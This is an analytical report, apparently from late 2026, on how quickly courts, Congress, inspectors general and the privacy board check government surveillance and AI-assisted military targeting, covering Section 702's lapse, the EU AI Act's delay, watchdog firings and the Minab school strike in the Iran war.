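After the *New York Times* exposed the warrantless interception in December 2005, the Bush administration asked the FISA court to approve it. In January 2007 a judge let the government choose its own targets, within limits, but in May another order required the court's approval for every target. Officials complained of an "intelligence gap" and sent Congress a proposal. In August Congress passed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that let the attorney general authorise the surveillance of people abroad for up to a year. It expired in February 2008, and that July Congress replaced it with the FISA Amendments Act, which contains Section 702 and gave the telephone companies the immunity that ended *Hepting*.

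Legislatures act quickly when the executive wants new powers and offers a reason to hurry. Congress passed a law 20 months after the public learned of the surveillance, but only three months after a court restricted it. In 2001, it passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks.

The phone programme was the exception, largely because of a sunset clause. A first reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014, two votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed. But the section of the PATRIOT Act behind the programme was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and its supporters lacked the votes to renew it unchanged. It lapsed, the NSA stopped collecting phone records, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the act, phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could ask for those linked to a particular number.

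The act allowed 180 days for the changeover, and the FISA court let bulk collection resume for most of that time. The new system was far narrower, but in 2017 the NSA still received more than 500 million call records, duplicates included, from orders on 40 targets. The agency shut the system down by 2019 after technical faults had given it records it had no right to hold. It had little use for the power by the time it expired in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed it.

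A legislature can thus respond to exposure by making the practice legal. Elected representatives may learn the facts and decide that they want the surveillance, so legalising it does not necessarily mean that oversight failed. The 2008 act also put the surveillance under yearly court review and gave it an expiry date. But by the time a legislature acts, the agency usually depends on the system. An agency deciding whether to start a doubtful programme can also hope that Congress will approve it later, which makes starting even more attractive.

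### How Section 702 lapsed while the surveillance went on

Congress has put an expiry date in every version of Section 702, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it has generally used renewals to amend the law. The amendments have both restricted and expanded the surveillance it allows. The 2024 renewal required FBI staff to get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before most searches for information about Americans, and removed the exceptions to a 2018 ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target. It also added drug trafficking to the permitted subjects, and Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center for Justice criticized it in testimony to Congress for greatly increasing the range of companies that the government can compel to help. By the government's count, the number of targets rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

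The 2024 renewal ran until 20 April 2026. That month, Republicans who wanted more privacy protection helped defeat a five-year extension and an 18-month one, according to Michigan Public's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). Congress passed a ten-day extension, and the House passed a three-year renewal with new oversight but no warrant requirement. The Senate declined to take it up, and both chambers agreed to extend for another 45 days, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

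In early June negotiators seemed to be nearing a deal to renew Section 702. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for public attacks on the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally support Section 702 refused to renew it while he was in line for the job. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 (Roll Call, 2026, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*), and the law expired at the end of the next day. The dispute over Pulte's appointment decided a vote that years of argument about privacy had made close.

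The surveillance continued because of how the law authorises it. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court a certification with their rules for choosing targets and for keeping and searching what they collect. If the court approves, the government can direct providers to hand over messages for up to a year and choose the individual targets itself. Under a transition clause in the 2008 act, any order or directive "shall continue in effect until" its own expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that the March certification runs to 17 March 2027, 278 days after the lapse.

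In general, if the court approves a certification *c* days before the sunset, the surveillance can continue for 365 − *c* days after the sunset. The government chooses when to apply, so an agency that expects Congress not to renew the law in time could schedule its application to continue surveillance for almost a year after the sunset.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that no court had tested whether a certification alone was enough. That is true of the present statute, but the FISA court ruled on a similar question after the Protect America Act expired in 2008. It held that directives issued under that act still bound a provider that had refused to comply. Providers now have little reason to resist, because the transition clause keeps their protection from lawsuits and a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan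 Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

Once the certification expires, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Seeking one for every target in 2025 would have meant about 960 applications a day, so most of the collection would have to end or move to another legal basis. Six days before the lapse, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, urged the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Warrantless interception began in 2001 on the president's authority alone, and such an order could put part of it back on that basis.

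A sunset without a transition clause would stop collection the day the law expired, but it would also make the threat of a lapse more effective in pushing members to renew. News From The States quoted Hamadanchy, of the ACLU, as saying that leaders use last-minute deadlines and warnings of terrorist attacks to win votes and avoid amendments. In June 2026 members could let the law lapse partly because they expected collection to continue.

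### The warrant dispute

Under Section 702, the government may target only foreigners abroad, but it also collects their conversations with Americans. The FBI can search the results for an American's name or email address without a warrant. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in April 2024 on a 212-212 tie.

Courts disagree about whether the Constitution already requires a separate warrant for such a search. A federal appeals court in New York suggested in 2019 that it might, and a trial judge agreed in December 2024 when the case came back. The FISA court has rejected the argument, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

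The case for renewing Section 702 rests on how much the agencies use the material collected under it. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on this material. In *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse*, from the Senate Republican Leader, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warns that losing the power would "degrade our worldwide combat lethality". In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay endangered lives at home and troops abroad.

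These are good reasons to keep collecting from foreigners, but they are much less relevant to the warrant, which would apply only to searches for Americans. The 60 percent figure doesn't measure how much of the briefing comes from those searches. The FBI's main objection to the warrant is that agents rarely have probable cause when they search early in an inquiry or look for the victims of a foreign hack. Warrant proposals usually make exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent, which would cover some of these cases but not all.

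FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net community, 2026). Himes and other supporters credit the 2024 reforms. The reforms played some part, but searches had already dropped to about 57,000 in 2023, after the FBI tightened its own rules under pressure from the court and Congress. Goitein says the FBI has failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher. If the official 2025 count is roughly right, the FBI made about 20 searches a day, which makes it harder to argue that warrants would overwhelm the courts.

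Both sides are arguing about searches in which a person types a name into a database. A model that reads every stored message and flags suspicious patterns might never use an American's name as a search term, so a rule that applies only to search terms might not cover it.

### Where renewal stands

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants the old Congress to renew Section 702 before then because he expects "a very different 702" afterwards. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told *Politico* that the plan was to attach the renewal to the defence bill. Members would then vote on the whole bill, and few would reject the military's annual policy over one provision.

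On 12 November, Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter from 27 groups asking congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. The groups want a warrant requirement and an end to government purchases of Americans' data from commercial brokers, which let agencies avoid warrants they would otherwise need. EFF (2026) had gone further in June, arguing that Congress should let the power lapse unless it added a warrant requirement. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that Wyden said he had never felt so close to real reform.

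Negotiators had not decided by 18 November whether to include the renewal in the defence bill, and the question was still open at the start of December. If they leave it out, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the certification expires. The lapse has therefore strengthened reformers' bargaining position, but it has not yet stopped any surveillance.

### Bills on AI surveillance

Members of Congress have proposed limits on government AI fairly quickly. In May 2025 senators from both parties introduced a bill to restrict face recognition at airport checkpoints. A Senate committee scheduled a vote on it that July, then dropped the vote after travel companies objected. In January 2026, about seven months after *404 Media* revealed Mobile Fortify, House Democrats introduced a bill to confine the app to ports of entry. In February a group of Democrats in both chambers proposed banning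 immigration agencies from using face recognition at all. In March, weeks after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without a human's authorisation.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Meanwhile, ICE extended its app to local police five months after the House bill appeared. Any bill that Congress has not passed will expire when the current two-year Congress ends on 3 January. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, and the Democrats among them will then have friendlier committee chairs, but President Trump can still veto them. A limit in the defence or funding bill would have a better chance, because a president can't veto the limit without also rejecting everything else in the bill.

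A bill to stop agencies buying personal data has come closest to becoming law. The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would cut off much of the commercial data that agencies feed into their AI systems, whichever model they use, so it is less likely to go out of date than a law on a particular app.

### The European Union postpones its rules

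The EU tried to legislate before most of the systems were in use. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the act came into force 39 months later, in August 2024. Chatbots became popular in the meantime, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for asylum and border decisions and many police tools for identifying people from biometric data or evaluating evidence. Providers must test these systems and build in logging, and the authorities that use them must assign trained people to oversee them.

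Most of those duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards that show providers how to comply were not ready. *The National Law Review* reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. The delay took eight months to pass, compared with 39 months for the original rules. The duties for police, migration and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

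There is a fair argument for waiting, since an authority can't easily prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But police forces did not have to postpone purchases, and they can use most high-risk systems for another 16 months without the new duties. The act also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, so a force that buys before December 2027 gets more than two extra years to meet the requirements.

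The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025, with wide exceptions, and the amendment left it in place. The act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Europe's armies and spy agencies never faced the deadlines that the amendment postponed.

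## What inspectors general and oversight boards can do in time

An inspector general works inside the agency and doesn't have to prove standing or win a vote, so discovery and access should be quick. Most of the time goes into the audit and then into waiting for the agency to act on it.

### How an audit runs

An inspector general's office first chooses what to review. The Department of Homeland Security's office (DHS OIG) identifies the main risks facing the department and links each project to one of them, according to its *FY22 Annual Work Plan* (2021). Members of Congress can also request a review, which the office may decline, or Congress can require one by statute. An office that sets most of its subjects once a year can easily miss an app that agents receive partway through the year.

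The office then announces the audit, states its objective and asks the agency for records. The law entitles the office to them, but agencies sometimes dispute which records that covers. In 2010 the FBI began withholding some material, such as grand jury records and wiretap information, from the Justice Department's inspector general until FBI lawyers had reviewed it. The department's legal office partly backed the FBI in 2015, and Congress settled the dispute in the inspector general's favour only in December 2016.

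During fieldwork, auditors interview staff and test samples of records. Federal auditing standards require enough evidence to support every finding. The auditors then send the agency a draft, usually allow about 30 days for comments, and publish the final report with the agency's reply. The agency then has six months to decide what to do about each recommendation and 12 months from the report to finish doing it. The only penalty for missing these dates is that the inspector lists the overdue items in a report to Congress.

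GAO's *DHS Office of Inspector General* (2021) measured how long the department's audits took from start to finish:

| | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits completed | 102 | 67 |
| Took a year or less | 79 (77%) | 7 (10%) |
| Took 12 to 18 months | 15 (15%) | 25 (37%) |
| Took more than 18 months | 8 (8%) | 35 (52%) |

The GAO found that the office had not tried to find out why its audits were taking longer and had no consistent process for handling the department's comments on drafts. These figures are old and come from one troubled office, so they may not describe inspectors in general. But the extra time matters for a fast-growing system. In the earlier illustration, where use doubles every 91 days, a total delay of 18 months instead of 12 multiplies exposure by about four.

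Inspectors can be much quicker when the problem is in plain view. In May 2019 staff from the same office made a surprise visit to a Border Patrol station in El Paso, found about 900 people in cells built for 125, and published an alert about three weeks later. Some questions about AI are nearly as simple. An inspector could find out in a day or two whether an agency had completed a privacy assessment before launching an app, and publish the answer without waiting for a full audit. Measuring how often the app misidentifies people would take far longer.

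### Two reviews that Congress ordered

A national security letter is a demand for records, such as a person's phone or bank records, that the FBI can send without a court order. In October 2001 the PATRIOT Act made these letters much easier to issue. Congress later passed a law, signed on 9 March 2006, that ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to review them, and he published his report exactly a year after the signing.

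From 2003 to 2005 the FBI made 143,074 requests through national security letters, about 130 a day. Fine's staff read 293 letters in 77 case files at four field offices and found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. The FBI had identified only 26 nationwide in three years. FBI headquarters staff had also sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters", which cited an emergency to request records at once and promised that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency, and no subpoena followed. Fine found no sign of criminal misconduct.

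This report led the FBI to ban exigent letters that month, set up a compliance office and move national security letters into a computer system that checked for the required approvals. Fine followed up with a 2008 report on the reforms and a 2010 report that found FBI staff had also obtained phone records through requests made by email, by telephone and even on sticky notes. His successor reported in 2014, seven years after the first review, that the FBI had still not fully carried out some of the recommendations.

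Congress also ordered the joint review of Stellar Wind, the surveillance programme that President Bush authorised in October 2001. The inspectors general of five agencies published their unclassified report on 10 July 2009, again exactly a year after the law that required it and 30 months after the programme had closed. Five former officials, including the attorney general and the director of the CIA, declined to be interviewed, and the inspectors had no power to compel them. Even the NSA's own inspector general did not learn of the programme until August 2002, ten months after it began.

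Little changed after the 2009 report. The inspectors recommended that the Justice Department consider whether it had to re-examine old prosecutions to see if defendants should have received material from the programme. But Congress had already authorised much of the surveillance in the same law that ordered the review. The 2007 report had more effect because the FBI was still sending the letters and its leaders were embarrassed by how the bureau had used them.

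| Review | Practice began | Review ordered or announced | Report | Months from order to report | Months from first use to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National security letters | October 2001 (wider powers) | March 2006 | March 2007 | 12 | 65 |
| Stellar Wind | October 2001 | July 2008 | July 2009 | 12 | 93 |
| Phone location data at Homeland Security | 2018 or earlier | December 2020 | September 2023 | 33 | About 60 |

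The two reviews with a legal deadline both took 12 months, probably because that was the deadline. An office can meet such a deadline by putting other work aside, so Congress can't set one for every review. But these two reviews show that an audit of a secret and legally complicated programme need not take three years.

### A recommendation to stop

An agency can reject an inspector general's recommendation to stop using a tool, as the third review in the table shows. In February 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that immigration agencies were buying location data from ordinary phone apps. The Homeland Security inspector general agreed to investigate late that year. In September 2023 his office reported that Customs and Border Protection, ICE and the Secret Service had used the data without completing the required privacy assessments. The office recommended that ICE stop using the data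 until it had completed an assessment. ICE disagreed, saying the data was important to its work, and kept the option of using it.

In January 2024 ICE said it had stopped buying phone location data. In autumn 2025 *404 Media* reported that the agency was buying access to it again. ICE's announcement came almost four years after the first press report of the purchases, and the pause lasted less than two. A court order would have lasted longer, because ICE would have needed a judge's permission to start again.

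Less confrontational recommendations can also stay open for years. DHS OIG (2023) found that the department had no up-to-date plan for managing its biometric systems because its 2015–2025 framework had fallen behind. The report made four recommendations on 25 September 2023, and Oversight.gov, where inspectors general publish their work, lists all four as open. If that listing is current, the department is more than two years past the 12-month limit. Meanwhile, it has put face recognition on its agents' phones.

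### Current audits of AI surveillance

The Homeland Security inspector general told Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine in a letter of 5 February 2026 that his office had announced an audit the day before (Cuffari, 2026). Auditors will examine how the department collects biometric and personal data for immigration enforcement, and whether it shares and protects the data lawfully. The senators had asked for an audit of immigration purchases only six days before the announcement, so the office had probably planned its audit already. CyberScoop's *DHS privacy probe will focus on biometric tracking by ICE, OBIM* reported that the auditors would concentrate on ICE and the department's biometric identity office, and might add others. DHS OIG's *Oversight Reviews of DHS Immigration Enforcement Programs and Operations* (2026) lists the audit as one of eight reviews of immigration enforcement, along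 with reviews of ICE's hiring and of fast-track deportation.

By then, ICE had been using its face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, for about nine months, and the public had known about it for seven. The department had prepared a preliminary privacy analysis of the app as early as February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An inspector who read such analyses as officials filed them could have started asking questions before ICE's agents had the app. If the audit takes more than 18 months, as over half did in fiscal 2020, the report will not appear before August 2027. That would be 27 months after ICE received the app and more than a year after local police forces began to get it.

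The Justice Department's inspector general published an audit in December 2024 of the obstacles to adopting AI at the FBI, such as recruitment, budgets, and the difficulty of knowing which commercial products contain AI. The Pentagon's inspector general reported on Project Maven in January 2022, nearly five years after the project began, and reviewed how officials monitored its contracts. Auditors handle such questions well, and the answers are useful, but neither review measured how often a system misidentified a person or object, which people targeted by such a system would want to know. Inspectors general have also taken up the 2026 war with Iran.

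### The firings of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump fired a group of inspectors general in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer, put the number at 17 and said that only two cabinet departments kept theirs. Those were Homeland Security and Justice, whose inspectors general oversee ICE and the FBI. Trump also fired the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch.

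The president may remove an inspector general but must notify Congress 30 days beforehand. Since Congress strengthened the rule in 2022, he must also give detailed reasons for each removal. Trump gave neither the notice nor the reasons when he fired inspectors general. Two senior senators, one from each party, wrote to ask for the reasons and got no answer, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*.

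Storch and seven others sued on 12 February 2025, arguing that the president had removed them without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Judge Ana Reyes ruled 224 days later, on 24 September. She concluded that the president had almost undoubtedly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors. She reasoned that he could give Congress proper notice and remove them again a month later, so losing that month was not the kind of irreparable harm that justifies an injunction. She called the failure to give notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025).

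Greenblatt, a former chair of the inspectors' council, welcomed the finding that the dismissals were illegal (*District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, 2025). The finding has had no practical effect so far. Judge Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a related one, and restarted it in July 2026. The two sides were preparing that summer to ask for a final judgment, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The inspectors can still win back pay, but the president began nominating replacements in March 2025. His nominee for inspector general at the Labor Department, Anthony D'Esposito, was a former Republican congressman.

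Audits continue after an inspector general leaves, because career staff do the work. But the inspector general decides what to audit next and how bluntly to write it up, and can now expect to lose the job without warning. Nobody can measure how many awkward audits were never started for that reason, because an inspector general who holds back leaves no more trace than one who found nothing wrong.

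The White House also influences funding for inspectors general. In October 2025 its budget office withheld funds from the inspectors' joint council, and Oversight.gov went offline. The office released some of the money after senators from both parties objected.

### The privacy board

The five-seat Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks had asked for such a body, arguing that more government power called for stronger checks (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Congress made the Board independent of the White House in 2007, but it had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, while the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk every day. The Senate confirmed its first full-time chairman in May 2013, a month before Snowden's leak.

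Once it was operating, the Board worked quickly, publishing its report on the phone programme on 23 January 2014, 232 days after the *Guardian*'s first story. The members concluded by three votes to two that the statute did not authorise the programme, more than 15 months before a federal appeals court reached the same conclusion. Members had security clearances and could question the agencies directly, so neither standing nor state secrets delayed them.

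The Board had less effect on compliance. President Obama met its members before they published their report, and he announced the first limits on searches six days before it came out. But the NSA went on collecting for another 22 months, until after both the new law and the court ruling. A quick report can help a government learn about a programme and decide what to do about it sooner, but someone else still has to stop it.

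In January 2025 the White House asked the Board's three Democratic members to resign, and fired them when they refused. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams. The Board needs a quorum of three to adopt official findings or open new investigations. Travis LeBlanc, one of the fired members, told Just Security that weaker oversight could leave Americans vulnerable to surveillance overreach.

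LeBlanc and another member, the computer scientist Edward Felten, sued on 24 February, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on 21 May. His order allowed LeBlanc to serve until January 2028 and Felten until January 2026 at the latest, unless the president had cause to remove them. An appeals panel suspended the order, and on 18 July 2025 the full court declined to reconsider the suspension (MLex, *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025). That October the court put the appeal on hold to wait for the Supreme Court (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). On 13 November 2026, James was still urging the judges to side with the members (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

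Felten's time ran out while the appeal was on hold. If LeBlanc wins and nobody else joins, the Board will have two members, one short of a quorum.

The staff have gone on working and, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, published two substantial reports in 2026. One found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct its resources, so the staff are still willing to criticise an agency. The other concluded that Section 702 was among the country's most valuable tools and that the recent reforms were helping privacy. Williams also published an article urging Congress to renew the power. She may well be right, but the full Board split three to two on Section 702 in September 2023, and the majority wanted a court to approve searches for information about Americans. All three members of that majority have since left, so Congress went into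 the 2026 debate without hearing their side from the Board.

### Who may fire a watchdog

The administration's case for removal rests on the opening of Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The argument is that voters can hold the president responsible for how officials use that power on his behalf only if he can dismiss them. The Supreme Court accepted this argument by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case brought by a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress could not protect the commissioners from removal at will. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported independent agencies.

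The argument has some force for watchdogs too, since an inspector general with an agenda could tie up an agency for years and voters couldn't do anything about it. In January 2025 the White House called the inspectors general it had fired "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", but it never gave Congress evidence about any of them. The notice rule exists to make a president produce that evidence. Government lawyers argued that the law did not require the president to wait 30 days after notifying Congress, Law360 reported.

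Defenders of the Board can answer that it has no executive power for the president to control. The commission in *Slaughter* writes binding rules, fines companies and sues them. The Board can't do any of this. It reads documents, asks questions and publishes advice, and it has to ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. The Court said that some offices may not have executive power at all. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) cites the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. On that test the Board's members have a good argument. Their argument from the statute is weaker, because it never says that the president needs a reason to remove them. Walton had to infer that requirement from the Board's purpose and design, and appeals judges may not do the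 same.

Inspectors general, by contrast, have investigators who make arrests, and they can subpoena companies, so a court would probably find that they exercise some executive power. But the notice rule only requires a president to give Congress his reasons before firing them. It doesn't limit what those reasons can be, and *Slaughter* didn't concern a rule like that. Reyes's ruling leaves the rule with little force, however, because ignoring it has no consequence except, perhaps, some back pay.

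The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a minimum number of members before an agency can act. This would be a restraint in the case of a regulator, because a president who fired the other party's commissioners would also stop the agency from working. But the same rule makes a watchdog easier to silence. The privacy board already has one, so a president who wants to avoid its scrutiny can stop its work by removing members.

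The president cannot fire the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is part of the legislative branch. The head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can begin the removal process. The GAO could review more AI surveillance, and its reports would not depend on who was president. However, the intelligence agencies have long resisted its auditors, and it too can only make recommendations.

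## AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the reviews that followed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Photographs of the ruins appeared almost at once, so the public learned of the strike with little of the delay that took up most of the time in the old surveillance cases. More than nine months later, the Pentagon still had not published the results of its investigation.

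### From sensor to strike

A person approves each strike, but AI now does much of the work that leads up to the approval. In the American system, which runs largely on Maven, the steps are roughly these:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and intercepted messages supply data. Maven combines more than 150 feeds, according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026).
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that look military, and language models such as Claude summarise documents about them.
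3. Maven suggests possible targets, and analysts add others.
4. Maven helps staff rank the targets and choose a weapon for each, taking account of things like fuel.
5. Analysts check that the target is what the file describes, military lawyers check that an attack would be legal, and a commander approves or refuses it.
6. Forces strike, and analysts study new images to see what the weapon hit.

Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that planners can do much of this by clicking and dragging in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

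Buildings the military already knows about usually go through a slower process. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, has built up a list of them over decades, and military lawyers review it. In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, people look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. AI mostly helps with targets that move or haven't been identified yet. The site in Minab probably went through the slower process.

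### The tempo, and the time left for a person

AI helped the US military strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to a *Washington Post* figure cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a similar figure for the joint American and Israeli attack and puts the total at 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day.

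The closest thing to an official count comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, who put the number of munitions at 13,629 in testimony to a Senate committee in May, according to The Intercept (2026). A large target can take several munitions, but if this figure and the target count were both exact, almost every target took only one. That seems unlikely, so at least one of the counts is probably imprecise, though they agree on the rough scale.

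Software can speed up the first four steps almost without limit, but in the fifth step someone has to read a file and think about it. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each target, 1,000 targets take 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. At an hour each, the shift would need 125 people. These are small numbers for the Pentagon, so a fast campaign doesn't require hasty approvals. But reviewers will have to rush if software multiplies the candidates and the number of trained reviewers stays the same.

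Cooper has said that humans make the final decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told Albergotti that people may come to rely too much on the machine and cut critical review short. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* also warns that analysts must still know when to question a recommendation.

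The best-known figure for a very short review comes from Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told *+972* and *Local Call* in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system marked, mostly to check that the target was a man. They said they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

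The denial and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because the denial is mostly about the rules and the officers were describing what they did. Nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to check the approval times. The Pentagon has published no comparable figure for Iran.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the force that answers to the supreme leader. The building was inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

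At least two missiles hit the school and the clinic beside it during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157, and some early tolls were above 175. According to Just Security, the weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country known to have used Tomahawks in the war.

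Most of the reported mistakes happened long before the war. A letter from 25 senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), summarises press reports about what the investigators found. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Other staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. In a separate letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such a concern.

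Someone inside the system knew of the school about seven years before the strike, but the information never reached the people choosing targets. The military could have discovered the error by linking two of its own databases, without an outside check.

Officials had one more chance to catch the problem shortly before the war, when the targeting software displayed warnings that some of the intelligence was old and needed rechecking. They ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", three people told CNN, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the attack. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated data showed that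 the United States had not done so.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Hegseth made "lethality" a priority and dissolved the department's civilian-protection mission before the war, according to ProPublica. The Intercept reported in August that Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. A full team could plausibly have caught the error, but nobody has shown that it would have looked at this site.

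### What is known about AI's part

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school or misread an image of it. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who built the target list. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software is good at noticing new walls and the school appeared in ordinary web searches. But his sources spoke within about the first week of the formal investigation and could not say whether anyone had asked for software to compare the images.

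The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but also says the school ended up on an AI-generated target list. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that the unpublished military report blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Crust News, a small outlet openly hostile to the administration, relays that account. As of early December, nobody outside the government could check the account against the report.

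The claims about human error and overreliance on AI can both be true. Even if the software doesn't mistake a classroom for a barracks, a planner can trust a neatly presented file more than its old data warrants, and dismiss a warning because hundreds of other targets are waiting. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures.

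*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan, on a hospital in 2015 and on a misidentified family in 2021. Those strikes show that American forces could hit the wrong people without the current version of Maven. AI gives them more chances to do so. If one entry in 500 on a target list is wrong, a force that strikes 20 targets a day will make its first mistake after about 25 days on average, and can then stop to look for others. A force that strikes 1,000 a day will make about two mistakes on the first day, before anyone has investigated either.

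Centcom declined in March to say what part AI had played, but Maven's records probably contain the evidence that would settle the question. They might show whether the software suggested or ranked the site, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and how long the approver spent on the file. If the fault was only an old database entry, the Pentagon can fix the database, but if staff trusted the software too much, it also needs slower approvals or better-trained reviewers.

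There is little sign so far that AI makes air strikes safer for civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The study came out in November 2026, nine years after Project Maven began.

### Each check against the strike

Days in the table run from the strike. The target totals come from press figures of more than 2,000 after six days and 13,000 after a month. The mid-March estimate assumes a steady pace between the two.

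| Date in 2026 | Day | Check | What happened | Targets struck by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 5 | Military's initial review | Press reports that US forces were probably responsible | About 2,000 |
| 11–12 March | 11–12 | Military investigation | Formal investigation opens | 4,000–5,000 (estimate) |
| About 12 March | 12 | Lawmakers' letter | More than 120 Democrats ask about AI and the school | 4,000–5,000 (estimate) |
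| April | 32–61 | Military investigation | Investigator submits a first version | About 13,000 |
| 19 May | 80 | Questions from Congress | Cooper says the investigation is "coming to an end" | 13,000 or more |
| 3 June | 95 | Inspectors general | Press reports a joint review of the war | 13,000 or more |
| 17 June | 109 | Senate defence bill | Draft would freeze much of Hegseth's travel budget | 13,000 or more |
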